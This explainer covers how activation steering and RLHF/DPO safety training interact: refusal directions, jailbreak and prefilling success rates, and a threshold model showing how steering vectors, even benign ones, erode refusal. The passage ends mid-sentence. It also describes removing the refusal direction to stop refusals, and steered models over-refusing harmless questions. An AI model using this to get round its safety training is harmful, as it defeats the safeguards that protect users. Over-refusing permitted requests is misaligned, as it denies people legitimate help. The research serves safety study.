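# Activation steering and RLHF safety training: how each affects the other

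## What are activation steering and preference-based safety training?

Activation steering and preference-based safety training are two ways to change how a large language model behaves after its main training on text. Steering changes the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, usually by adding a fixed vector to them. Preference-based safety training uses judgements about which of two answers is better to change the model's weights, the stored parameters that produce those numbers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text predictors into chat assistants that follow instructions and decline dangerous requests.

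*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with prompting by what each one changes: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations in between. A developer can switch a steering vector off between answers, whereas undoing training generally means going back to a saved copy of the old weights. Steering and training can be used together, and most chat models that people steer have already had safety training.

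### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta often used in steering research, has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

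Neither module overwrites the vector. As Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inference-Time Intervention*, each layer reads the current vector, does its computation and adds the result back. For a vector x entering a layer:

y = x + Attention(x)

x_next = y + MLP(y)

This running total is the residual stream, and its value for a given token at a given layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

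The additive design makes steering simple. A vector added to the stream at layer 13 stays in the running total and is part of every later layer's input, unless one of those layers adds something that cancels it.

### Building and applying a steering vector

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models tend to encode a concept as a direction in activation space, so moving an activation along that direction strengthens the concept. There are exceptions. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. Ostermann and colleagues base their argument on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough to be useful.

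The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means. Researchers take one set of examples that show a behaviour and another set that don't, record the activations at the same layer, average each set and subtract:

v = mean(activations with the behaviour) − mean(activations without it)

To steer the model, they add the vector to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A positive value strengthens the behaviour and a negative value weakens it. Steering normally adds the vector again for each new token, as in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

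Suppose the behaviour is brevity, and activations have three numbers instead of thousands. Two prompts asking for a short answer give (4, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 3), whose mean is (3, 1, 3). Two prompts asking for a long answer give (0, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 1), whose mean is (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the difference, v = (2, −1, 2). If a new prompt produces the activation h = (1, 2, 0), the steered activation is h + αv. With α = 1 this is (3, 1, 2). With α = 0.5 it is (2, 1.5, 1), a smaller change in the same direction. With α = −1, which should lengthen the answer, it is (−1, 3, −2). The later layers then use the steered activation in place of h.

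*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced an early method, Activation Addition, which can build a vector from as few as two prompts and leaves the model's weights frozen. But a single pair gives a noisy vector, so in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over many pairs. The prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, so their activations differed mostly in the behaviour itself. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

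They applied their vectors to versions of Llama 2 that had already been through RLHF, and the vectors still worked. One behaviour they tested was corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to oneself. On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of +1 and 0.45 with −1. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and fell slightly with both multipliers, to 0.60 and 0.56.

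Raising α increases control only up to a point. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they kept to a narrower range. Li and colleagues steered models toward truthfulness by shifting activations in selected attention heads. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, which asks about common misconceptions, this raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model. But in their tests on the related LLaMA-7B, steering harder eventually lowered that combined score, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative.

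### Offsets, scaling and weight edits

Adding αv moves every activation by the same amount. An alternative is to change only how much of the behaviour an activation already contains. This takes a unit direction d, which is v divided by its length. In the example v has length 3, so d = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The dot product dᵀh is the component of h along d: a single number for how far the activation points toward brevity. Scaling that component gives:

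h′ = h + a·d(dᵀh)

Setting a = 1 doubles the component, and setting a = −1 removes it. The example below applies the three operations to two activations, one with a brevity component of 6 and the other with none.

| Starting activation | Component along d | Add v (α = 1) | Double the component | Remove the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 4) | 6 | (7, −1, 6), component 9 | (9, −2, 8), component 12 | (1, 2, 0), component 0 |
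| (1, 2, 0) | 0 | (3, 1, 2), component 3 | (1, 2, 0), component 0 | (1, 2, 0), component 0 |

The methods differ in the bottom row, where an offset can introduce brevity but scaling cannot, because there is none to scale. However, an offset takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies as a major limitation. The same α can therefore leave two activations in quite different places.

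The choice also determines how a developer can deploy the change. Inference-time steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds the vector through a runtime hook, which is code that intercepts the activation during the computation. Embedded steering writes the change into the weights, so any copy of the modified model includes it and needs no extra code.

Scaling embeds neatly. A module's contribution to the residual stream has the form Wz, where z is the module's internal result and W is its final weight matrix. To amplify brevity, the developer replaces W with:

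W′ = W + a·d dᵀW

Multiplying by z gives W′z = Wz + a·d(dᵀWz), which is the scaling formula with Wz in place of h. This holds for every z, so editing W once in advance has the same effect as scaling that module's output each time the model runs.

No weight matrix W′ can reproduce a constant offset, because it would have to satisfy W′z = Wz + αv for every z, and when z is zero the left side is zero while the right side is αv. Adding the offset requires either a runtime hook or a bias term, which is a fixed vector that some layers add after multiplying by W. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset cannot go into the weights, yet Li and colleagues released a Llama 2 model with one built in. There is no contradiction, because the impossibility applies to the matrices and Li and colleagues set bias terms.

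Glass and colleagues tested the brevity edit on five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, setting a = 1 at every layer produced degenerate text, so they tuned the strength layer by layer. The average answer then shrank from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. Their test prompts already included an instruction to be very brief, so the edit presumably had a brevity component to amplify.

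### What training does to the weights

Safety training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For each token in an example, training raises the probability that the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the prompt asks how to hotwire a car and the example declines, the model becomes more likely to produce that refusal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update. It trains the model toward a specific answer but provides no direct information about which other answers would have been bad, or how bad.

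RLHF supplies a grade for the whole answer. The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank the model's outputs. After an SFT stage on about 13,000 prompts, they trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. Training fits the scores so that

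P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. A score gap of 2 thus means a predicted preference of about 88%. If the people doing the ranking prefer a polite refusal to car-theft instructions, the reward model learns to score the refusal higher.

The language model then writes its own answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

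average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model).

KL divergence measures how far one distribution over next tokens is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that optimises the score without restraint will learn to produce answers that score well but read badly. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

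Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It works from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β × [log-probability gain of the chosen answer − log-probability gain of the rejected answer]),

with both gains measured against the frozen copy. The signal to the weights is therefore to widen the gap. That doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely: Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers and simply lowers the rejected one further, with effects on other possible answers that remain poorly understood. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also trains on pairs, but combines an SFT-like pull toward the chosen answer with a small penalty on the rejected one, and needs no frozen copy.

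Preference pairs can also be used to build a steering vector. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, used one set of harmful requests, each with a good and a bad response, both to build a harmlessness vector and to train a comparison model with DPO. The vector keeps only the average difference between good and bad responses, whereas DPO can learn a different adjustment for each kind of request.

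Like steering, a weight update shifts the model's activations, since changing a weight matrix W by ΔW adds ΔW·z to the stream, where z is the matrix's input. That shift varies with the input, while a plain steering vector is fixed. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied steering in which the shift is learned and can depend on the input. They showed that, for small changes, such steering can closely reproduce fine-tuning if it acts at the right place in the layer. On average, learned steering at the end of each layer came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters.

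The equivalence is limited, though, because each method can express functions that the other can't. In the simplified model, a layer outputs x + F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is what the MLP adds. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights changes only F(x), while steering after the addition can only change x and F(x) together.

Commercial training in 2026 is more elaborate than any of these outlines. Lambert describes recipes in which preference training is one of several stages. Others include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and, at some labs, merging many specialist models into one. Experiments on steering and safety training mostly use smaller open-weight models and simpler recipes, and how much their results apply to commercial models is an open question.

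### The refusal direction and the safety measures

Much of the research on steering and safety concerns refusal, the most visible behavior that safety training teaches. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and found one direction in each model that largely controlled whether it refused. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B replied to a request for three physical benefits of yoga that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous.

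Some of the 13 models had been through preference training and others had only had supervised fine-tuning, so the refusal direction doesn't appear to be specific to RLHF. It also may not account for all refusals, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

Two measures recur in this work. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. False refusal, or over-refusal, is the refusal of a harmless request, such as the yoga question. Both measures are needed to judge a model, because one that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless.

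Researchers count successes differently, so ASR figures from different papers should be compared with care. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) define ASR as the proportion of completions that bypass refusal, but a completion can bypass refusal without containing anything harmful. Arditi and colleagues note that searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" doesn't show whether the other answers are harmful or even coherent, so they added a classifier that judges the content. In their main test, Stickland and colleagues had a language model grade toxicity from one to four and counted a three or four as a successful attack.

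### Four ways the two can interact

Steering and safety training meet inside the same network, and four different things can happen there:

- Steering can weaken trained safety. A vector pushes activations into states that the model never encountered in training, and the refusals it learned may not hold up there.
- Training can cancel steering. A developer may embed a behaviour in the weights and then fine-tune the model on something else, which is the situation that Glass and colleagues set out to test.
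- The model can resist steering as it answers. In this case nobody retrains anything: the vector stays on, and the model's own computation pulls the answer back toward what it would have written anyway.
- The two can be trained to coexist. Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned a model with steering vectors switched on, penalising any departure from its normal answers to ordinary questions, so that later steering would do less collateral damage.

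## Do steering and safety training act on the same behaviours?

Steering and safety training act on largely the same behaviours. Researchers have steered refusal, sycophancy, corrigibility, toxicity and social bias, and developers train chat models on most of these too. It is harder to tell whether the two methods change a behaviour through the same internal mechanism. A steering vector could push activations along the direction that safety training strengthened, or it could produce the same refusals through different parts of the network. This matters to anyone who wants to use both, because if they share a mechanism, the second method adds less and any damage to that mechanism weakens both.

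### The same behaviours before and after training

Panickssery and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on behaviours. They steered the RLHF-trained Llama 2 Chat on seven: refusal, sycophancy, corrigibility, hallucination, survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. They also computed vectors from the base model, before chat training, and added them to the chat model. These vectors still worked, especially at layers 10 to 15.

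The base and chat models' steering vectors become less similar in deeper layers, except for a peak in similarity between layers 7 and 15. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model worked best at layer 13, which is within that range and so roughly where chat training had changed the directions least. This suggests that the base model already represented these behaviours and that RLHF left the representations usable. It is weaker evidence about how RLHF changes behaviour, because training could leave a direction intact and change other parts of the model.

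Other comparisons of base and trained models are less encouraging. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found steering far less effective on instruction-tuned models than on their base versions. They tested three steering methods on four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in both versions. One task was to work any of 60 topics into answers to generic prompts such as "Tell a story", and the other was to remove toxicity. When steering did get the topic into an instruction-tuned model's answer, the text was less fluent and followed the prompt less closely.

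Instruction tuning often combines imitation with preference training, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone. A chat model has also learned to stick to the user's request, and a vector for an unrelated topic works against this. Vectors for behaviours such as refusal may be easier to steer with.

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues compared the effects of steering on social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, a side effect that an aggregate score can hide. They hypothesise that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so a vector for one behaviour overlaps with others. Whatever the cause, a vector can clearly affect a fine-tuned model without having its intended effect.

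### Does steering add anything to training?

Combining steering with safety training gives a rough test of whether they work through the same mechanism. Their effects should add up if they work independently, whereas the second method should add less if they share a mechanism. The test is rough because when a behaviour is already rare, the second method can't reduce it much further, whether or not the two share a mechanism.

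In 2024, Stickland and colleagues applied a harmlessness vector to a version of Llama 2 7B Chat trained with DPO. Half of the DPO data consisted of the pairs used to build the vector. DPO alone cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, from 20.3% to 14.3%, and adding the vector cut it to 13.4%. In a harsher test called prefilling, the attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. DPO alone cut the success rate of this attack from 92% to 78%, and adding the vector raised it to 80%, a difference of one request out of the 50 tested. Steering also lowered the DPO model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, from 6.43 to 6.17.

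Stronger steering didn't reduce attacks on the DPO model any further. Stickland and colleagues suggest that the vector added little because it came from data similar to the training data. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no vector from different data to compare it with.

Without DPO, the vector lowered the original model's jailbreak rate by 0.8 percentage points at a strength of 0.25. After DPO, it lowered the rate by 0.9 points at half that strength. The models differed only at higher strengths. At 0.75, the original model's prefill attack success rate fell from 92% to 74%, though output quality also fell sharply (MT-Bench dropped from 6.53 to 4.67), while the DPO model had stopped improving at 0.125. The vector was therefore weak even without DPO, and DPO seems to have removed the further gains it gave at higher strengths.

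Panickssery and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 2 7B Chat toward or away from a behaviour, then steered the fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned it on the same multiple-choice questions they had used to derive their steering vectors. GPT-4 scored how much of the behaviour appeared in open-ended answers on a ten-point scale, with 50 test prompts per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Original model | Trained toward | Trained and steered toward | Trained away | Trained and steered away | Trained away, steered toward |
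|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 6.49 | 7.28 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 2.92 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 5.12 | 5.80 | 3.96 | 3.02 | 4.22 |
| Immediate reward | 1.65 | 3.50 | 6.16 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 6.00 |
| AI coordination | 0.26 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 8.86 | 8.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 | 4.34 | 4.36 | 4.34 |

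Steering added to the effect of training in both directions for corrigibility, hallucination and immediate reward. The behaviours otherwise differed a lot. For immediate reward, the vector overrode the training, raising the score of a model trained away from the behaviour from 0.92 to 6.00. For survival instinct, training reduced the score to zero and the vector couldn't raise it again.

Refusal is the exception, because steering toward it lowered the refusal-trained model's score from 5.34 to 4.42. Steering may have overshot, since it adds a constant offset regardless of how much refusal is already present. But the same vector barely changed open-ended refusal in the original model (the score stayed between 4.60 and 4.62), so it makes a poor test. Panickssery and colleagues also didn't optimise the fine-tuning, and they expect that better training would leave less for steering to add.

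Even before these results, people disagreed about whether the effects of steering and fine-tuning add together. In Turner's forum post *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, one of the researchers recalls predicting that they would. A commenter objected that fine-tuning had already removed the sycophancy and that steering did nothing more. Turner replied that both methods had cut sycophancy to about zero, so the test could not show any further benefit, and offered to run a harder one. The post does report that the effects add together for *increasing* sycophancy, as judged by Claude 2, but the table above, with GPT-4 as judge, shows no such gain.

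Turner also argued that steering and fine-tuning should add to each other's effects. Once a model gives the right answer with a probability near 1, further fine-tuning on that question teaches it almost nothing. A steering vector comes from comparing the model's activations under both answers, and those still differ, so steering can still have an effect. Another commenter suspected that much of steering's advantage exists because ordinary fine-tuning uses the data badly, and would disappear if fine-tuning gave more weight to answers that the model had found unlikely.

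### Can training write a steering vector into the weights?

There is a theoretical reason to expect some common ground, at least for DPO. A model scores each possible next token t by taking the dot product of its final activation h with a vector e_t that belongs to that token. The log-probability of the token is this score minus a normalising term, which is the same for every token. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the normalising term. For a preferred token y⁺ and a rejected token y⁻ after the same prompt x, this leaves:

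log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = v · h(x), where v = e_y⁺ − e_y⁻

DPO tries to widen this gap, and the gap grows fastest when h moves along v. Suppose the preferred token is "Sorry", with vector (2, 0), and the rejected one is "Sure", with vector (0, 1). Then v = (2, −1). An activation of (1, 1) gives a gap of 1. Adding v turns the activation into (3, 0) and the gap into 6. The gain of 5 is the same for every starting activation, because it equals v · v, so the best direction doesn't depend on the prompt. From this, *MetaSteer* (2026) derives an approximation in which DPO acts like steering:

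h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + αd*

Here h₀ is the activation before training and d* is one fixed direction. The derivation is limited to a single pair of tokens and the final activation, and it assumes a small change. In practice, DPO compares whole answers, which involve many token pairs with different values of v, and it changes weights throughout the network. The formula makes it plausible that a fixed direction is part of what DPO learns, but experiments are needed to determine how large a part.

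*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that training can store a steering vector. Its aim is to explain subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs even though they are unrelated to it. In the standard version, researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to cats, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, and the copy comes to prefer cats.

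The proposed explanation is that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Over training, the student's activations moved steadily toward the teacher's direction. Students trained on ordinary number sequences showed almost no alignment with it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Resetting the student's component along the learned direction to its value in the original model removed over half of the acquired preference.

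They then dropped the instruction and steered the teacher directly. The vectors included ones for moods and styles, such as happiness, pirate speech and conciseness, and random directions with no meaning. In every case, fine-tuning on the steered teacher's outputs moved the student's activations in the teacher's direction and made the student better at predicting steered text. The visible behaviour transferred only when the vector had a strong steering effect. Across 16 animal preferences, students also tended to take on a preference more when its vector worked better for steering (a rank correlation of 0.75).

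So weight training and steering can move a model's activations to the same place, but this depends on the training method. The effect was strongest with LoRA and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales each parameter's updates separately. It was weaker and less consistent under full fine-tuning, and plain gradient descent reached a similar training loss without passing on the trait. The training data were also unusual because a steered model wrote them. Safety training uses data from people's preferences or a reward model, so there may be no single vector for it to recover.

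### Refusal involves more than one direction

A single direction is too simple a model of refusal, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites several findings against it. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe refusal as a cone in activation space that contains several independent directions, with the usual difference-of-means direction as its axis. Pan and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and Wu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish recognising a harmful request from refusing it.

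A model could therefore recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. The standard refusal vector does not separate recognising harm from refusing, because it is computed from two sets of prompts that differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. When Cheng and colleagues translated the effect of refusal vectors on individual attention heads into vocabulary, they found words about harm as well as words about forbidding and apologising. Training and steering could therefore both raise the refusal rate in different ways, one by making the model better at recognising harm and the other by making it more willing to decline.

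Refusal vectors that point in different directions can still act through mostly the same connections in a model. Cheng and colleagues built refusal vectors in three ways: by difference of means, by training the vector to imitate example answers, and by training it on preference pairs. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which connections between the model's modules carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections accounted for at least 85% of it, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%.

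Connections found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, while random sets of connections twice as large carried less than 10%. This part of the study covered two small models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, with all the vectors added at the same layer. It compared steering vectors only with each other, so it doesn't show whether trained weights use the same connections. But the results do mean that low cosine similarity is poor evidence of a different mechanism.

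### Three ways of training a model to refuse

Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to refuse harmful requests. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and what they call reasoning-augmented SFT, where each example includes written reasoning about whether the request is safe. All three methods updated all of the models' weights. The researchers then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak (2,000 disguised harmful requests) and StrongREJECT (420 requests in seven attack styles), and the false refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

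| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | WildJailbreak ASR | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| | StrongREJECT ASR | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| | False refusal | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma | WildJailbreak ASR | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| | StrongREJECT ASR | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| | False refusal | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen | WildJailbreak ASR | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
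| | StrongREJECT ASR | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| | False refusal | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success rate throughout, and it caused less false refusal than plain SFT in all three models. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the training data differed. The two SFT methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless instructions. ORPO requires pairs of answers, so it was trained on 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. This difference may explain some of ORPO's advantage and some of its false refusal.

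The study also excluded online methods such as RLHF with PPO, where the model trains on answers it generates during training, because the changing data would have made the comparison harder to control. Its results therefore apply to other preference-training methods only to the extent that those methods resemble ORPO.

To compare how the training methods changed the models internally, the researchers used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction at every layer of each trained model. Every method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than either did to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma's later layers, the similarity between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. In Llama, the directions reconverged least in the middle layers.

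Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning examples install a different kind of pathway. That could be right, but given the findings of Cheng and colleagues, the angles alone can't establish it. Part of the gap may also have a simpler explanation. Reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen begin every reply by reasoning about the request, whether or not it is harmful. At the end of the prompt, they are about to start reasoning, while an SFT or ORPO model is about to refuse or comply. The activations at that point might differ for this reason alone.

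### Which layers and components carry refusal?

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts does not necessarily affect the model's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find out what does. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activation at one layer with the activation from a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model moved from refusing toward complying. A score of 1 means the swap produced the full change, and 0 means it had no effect. They then did the same for individual attention heads and MLPs, where a positive score means the component supports refusal and a negative score means it suppresses refusal.

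Late layers had the largest effect in every model, but the components differed:

- In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from a single attention head in layer 30 that held refusal back (−0.33). After reasoning SFT it came from the MLP in layer 31, which strongly supported refusal (+0.90). ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs.
- In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread support for refusal fairly evenly over all the components tested (+0.24 to +0.47). Reasoning SFT produced an uneven pattern, with one MLP supporting refusal (+0.25) and another holding it back (−0.44).
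- In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training. The top MLPs supported refusal after SFT and ORPO, but after reasoning SFT the one in layer 31 held it back (−0.36).

The training method changes how the network produces a refusal, but the starting model matters at least as much. Gemma's SFT and ORPO versions are more like each other than either is like the Llama model trained the same way. The exact components identified in Gemma are somewhat uncertain because many had similar scores. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of components after SFT and ORPO was unstable, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39.

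The models also differed in their remaining weaknesses. After SFT, role-play requests still succeeded 65% of the time against Llama. Qwen resisted role-play better but was more vulnerable to requests in scrambled or encoded text, and one such attack still worked 18.3% of the time after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary because there were only 60 requests per attack style.

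### How the trained models respond to steering

Adding each model's own refusal direction to its activations sharply reduced general ability in Llama, as measured by accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. The SFT model's accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a strength of 5 and to zero at 10. At the same strengths, the ORPO model's accuracy fell from 28.5% to 11.5% and then to zero, and the reasoning model's fell from 31.5% to 24.5% and then to 4.0%. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed at strengths up to 20.

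Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that safety and general knowledge share representations in Llama and are separate in Gemma. That is possible, but the test is weak evidence for it. Random guessing on four options scores 25%, so the Llama models had little measurable ability to lose, and a score of zero suggests that they stopped producing valid answers. The researchers also used the same steering strengths for all three models, although the models' activations differ in scale. A strength of 5 may therefore perturb Llama much more than Gemma.

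They compared steering at two sets of layers in Gemma and Qwen. The five layers they call recognition layers are those where the refusal direction is largest relative to the activations, and the five execution layers are those with the largest effect in the patching test. The table gives the change from strength 0 to strength 20 when steering toward refusal, with ASR measured on 250 WildJailbreak prompts.

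| Model and training | ASR, recognition layers | MMLU, recognition layers | ASR, execution layers | MMLU, execution layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 | 38.0 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 40.5 |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 | 18.8 → 8.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 |

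Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering at recognition layers is consistently more effective. That holds for the first three rows, but for Qwen with ORPO, steering at execution layers cut the ASR slightly more and did not change MMLU. The advantage in the other rows may simply be because the recognition layers come earlier in Gemma, which leaves more of the network to act on the change.

Small differences in this table mean little. Each figure comes from a single run. The two Qwen ORPO columns should agree at strength 0, but their MMLU scores are 49.5% and 57.0%. The researchers acknowledge that their steering code could alter results even at zero strength. The large drops, such as the one for Gemma with reasoning SFT, are much harder to attribute to noise.

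### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Nguyen and colleagues propose a trilemma based on these results. They argue that safety training should spread refusal over many components, allow steering toward safety without loss of capability, and permit corrections through small local edits. None of their methods achieved all three.

Their reasons don't fit the criteria well. They fault reasoning SFT for the work of generating the reasoning, which isn't one of the three criteria. They count false refusal in Gemma with ORPO as a failure to separate safety from capability, but the model's MMLU score stayed at 44% to 47% when they steered it toward refusal. Gemma with ORPO does well by the first two criteria, and steering whole layers away from refusal cut its main fault, false refusals, from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the ASR rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

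It fails only on a strict reading of the third criterion, which asks for edits to single components. Steering one attention head slightly increased Gemma's false refusals after ORPO and had little effect on its ASR after SFT. In Llama it produced repetitive nonsense. But if refusal is spread evenly over many components, changing one should have little effect, so the first and third criteria conflict almost by definition. The experiments support the narrower claim that no tested combination of model and training clearly met all three criteria, and that how close each came depended heavily on the base model.

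## Can steering weaken what safety training taught?

Steering can make a chat model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, even when the developer built the vector for a harmless purpose. Researchers have seen this with vectors meant to make a model produce JSON, agree with the user or refuse fewer harmless questions. The increase in the share of harmful requests answered ranges from zero to tens of percentage points, depending on the model, the vector and whether someone is also trying to get past the refusal.

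### Refusal as a threshold on a score

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, describe refusal as a threshold. Let h be the model's activation for a request, and let w be a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The dot product w·h is then a harmfulness score, and the model refuses if the score is above zero. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes:

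w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The shift is the same for every request because it depends only on the steering strength α and on w·v, which measures how far the steering vector points along the harmfulness direction. The way steering vectors are usually computed doesn't make w·v zero. A difference of means captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples, including any difference in how safe or permissible the model represents them as being.

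Suppose a harmful request scores 2.0 and w·v is −0.6. The table shows what happens to the request when it is made directly and when it is inside a hostile prompt that lowers the score by 1.0.

| Steering strength | Score, direct request | Score, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2.0 (refuses) | 1.0 (refuses) |
| α = 2 | 0.8 (refuses) | −0.2 (answers) |
| α = 4 | −0.4 (answers) | −1.4 (answers) |

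At α = 4, the model answers the request even without the hostile prompt. At α = 2, it still refuses the direct request, so a simple safety test would miss the problem, but its margin has fallen by more than half and the hostile prompt now gets it to answer.

A vector with w·v = +0.6 would instead make refusals harder to break. It would also raise the scores of harmless questions. One that scored −0.5 would reach +0.1 at α = 1, so the model would refuse it.

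A single score is a simplification because refusal involves several directions and later layers transform whatever steering adds. But it leads to two testable predictions. The damage should depend on the overlap between v and w, and it should often appear under attack before it appears on direct requests.

### The first few words of an answer

Safety training may also act mostly on how an answer begins. Xiong and colleagues take this idea from Qi and colleagues (2024), who call it shallow safety alignment. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

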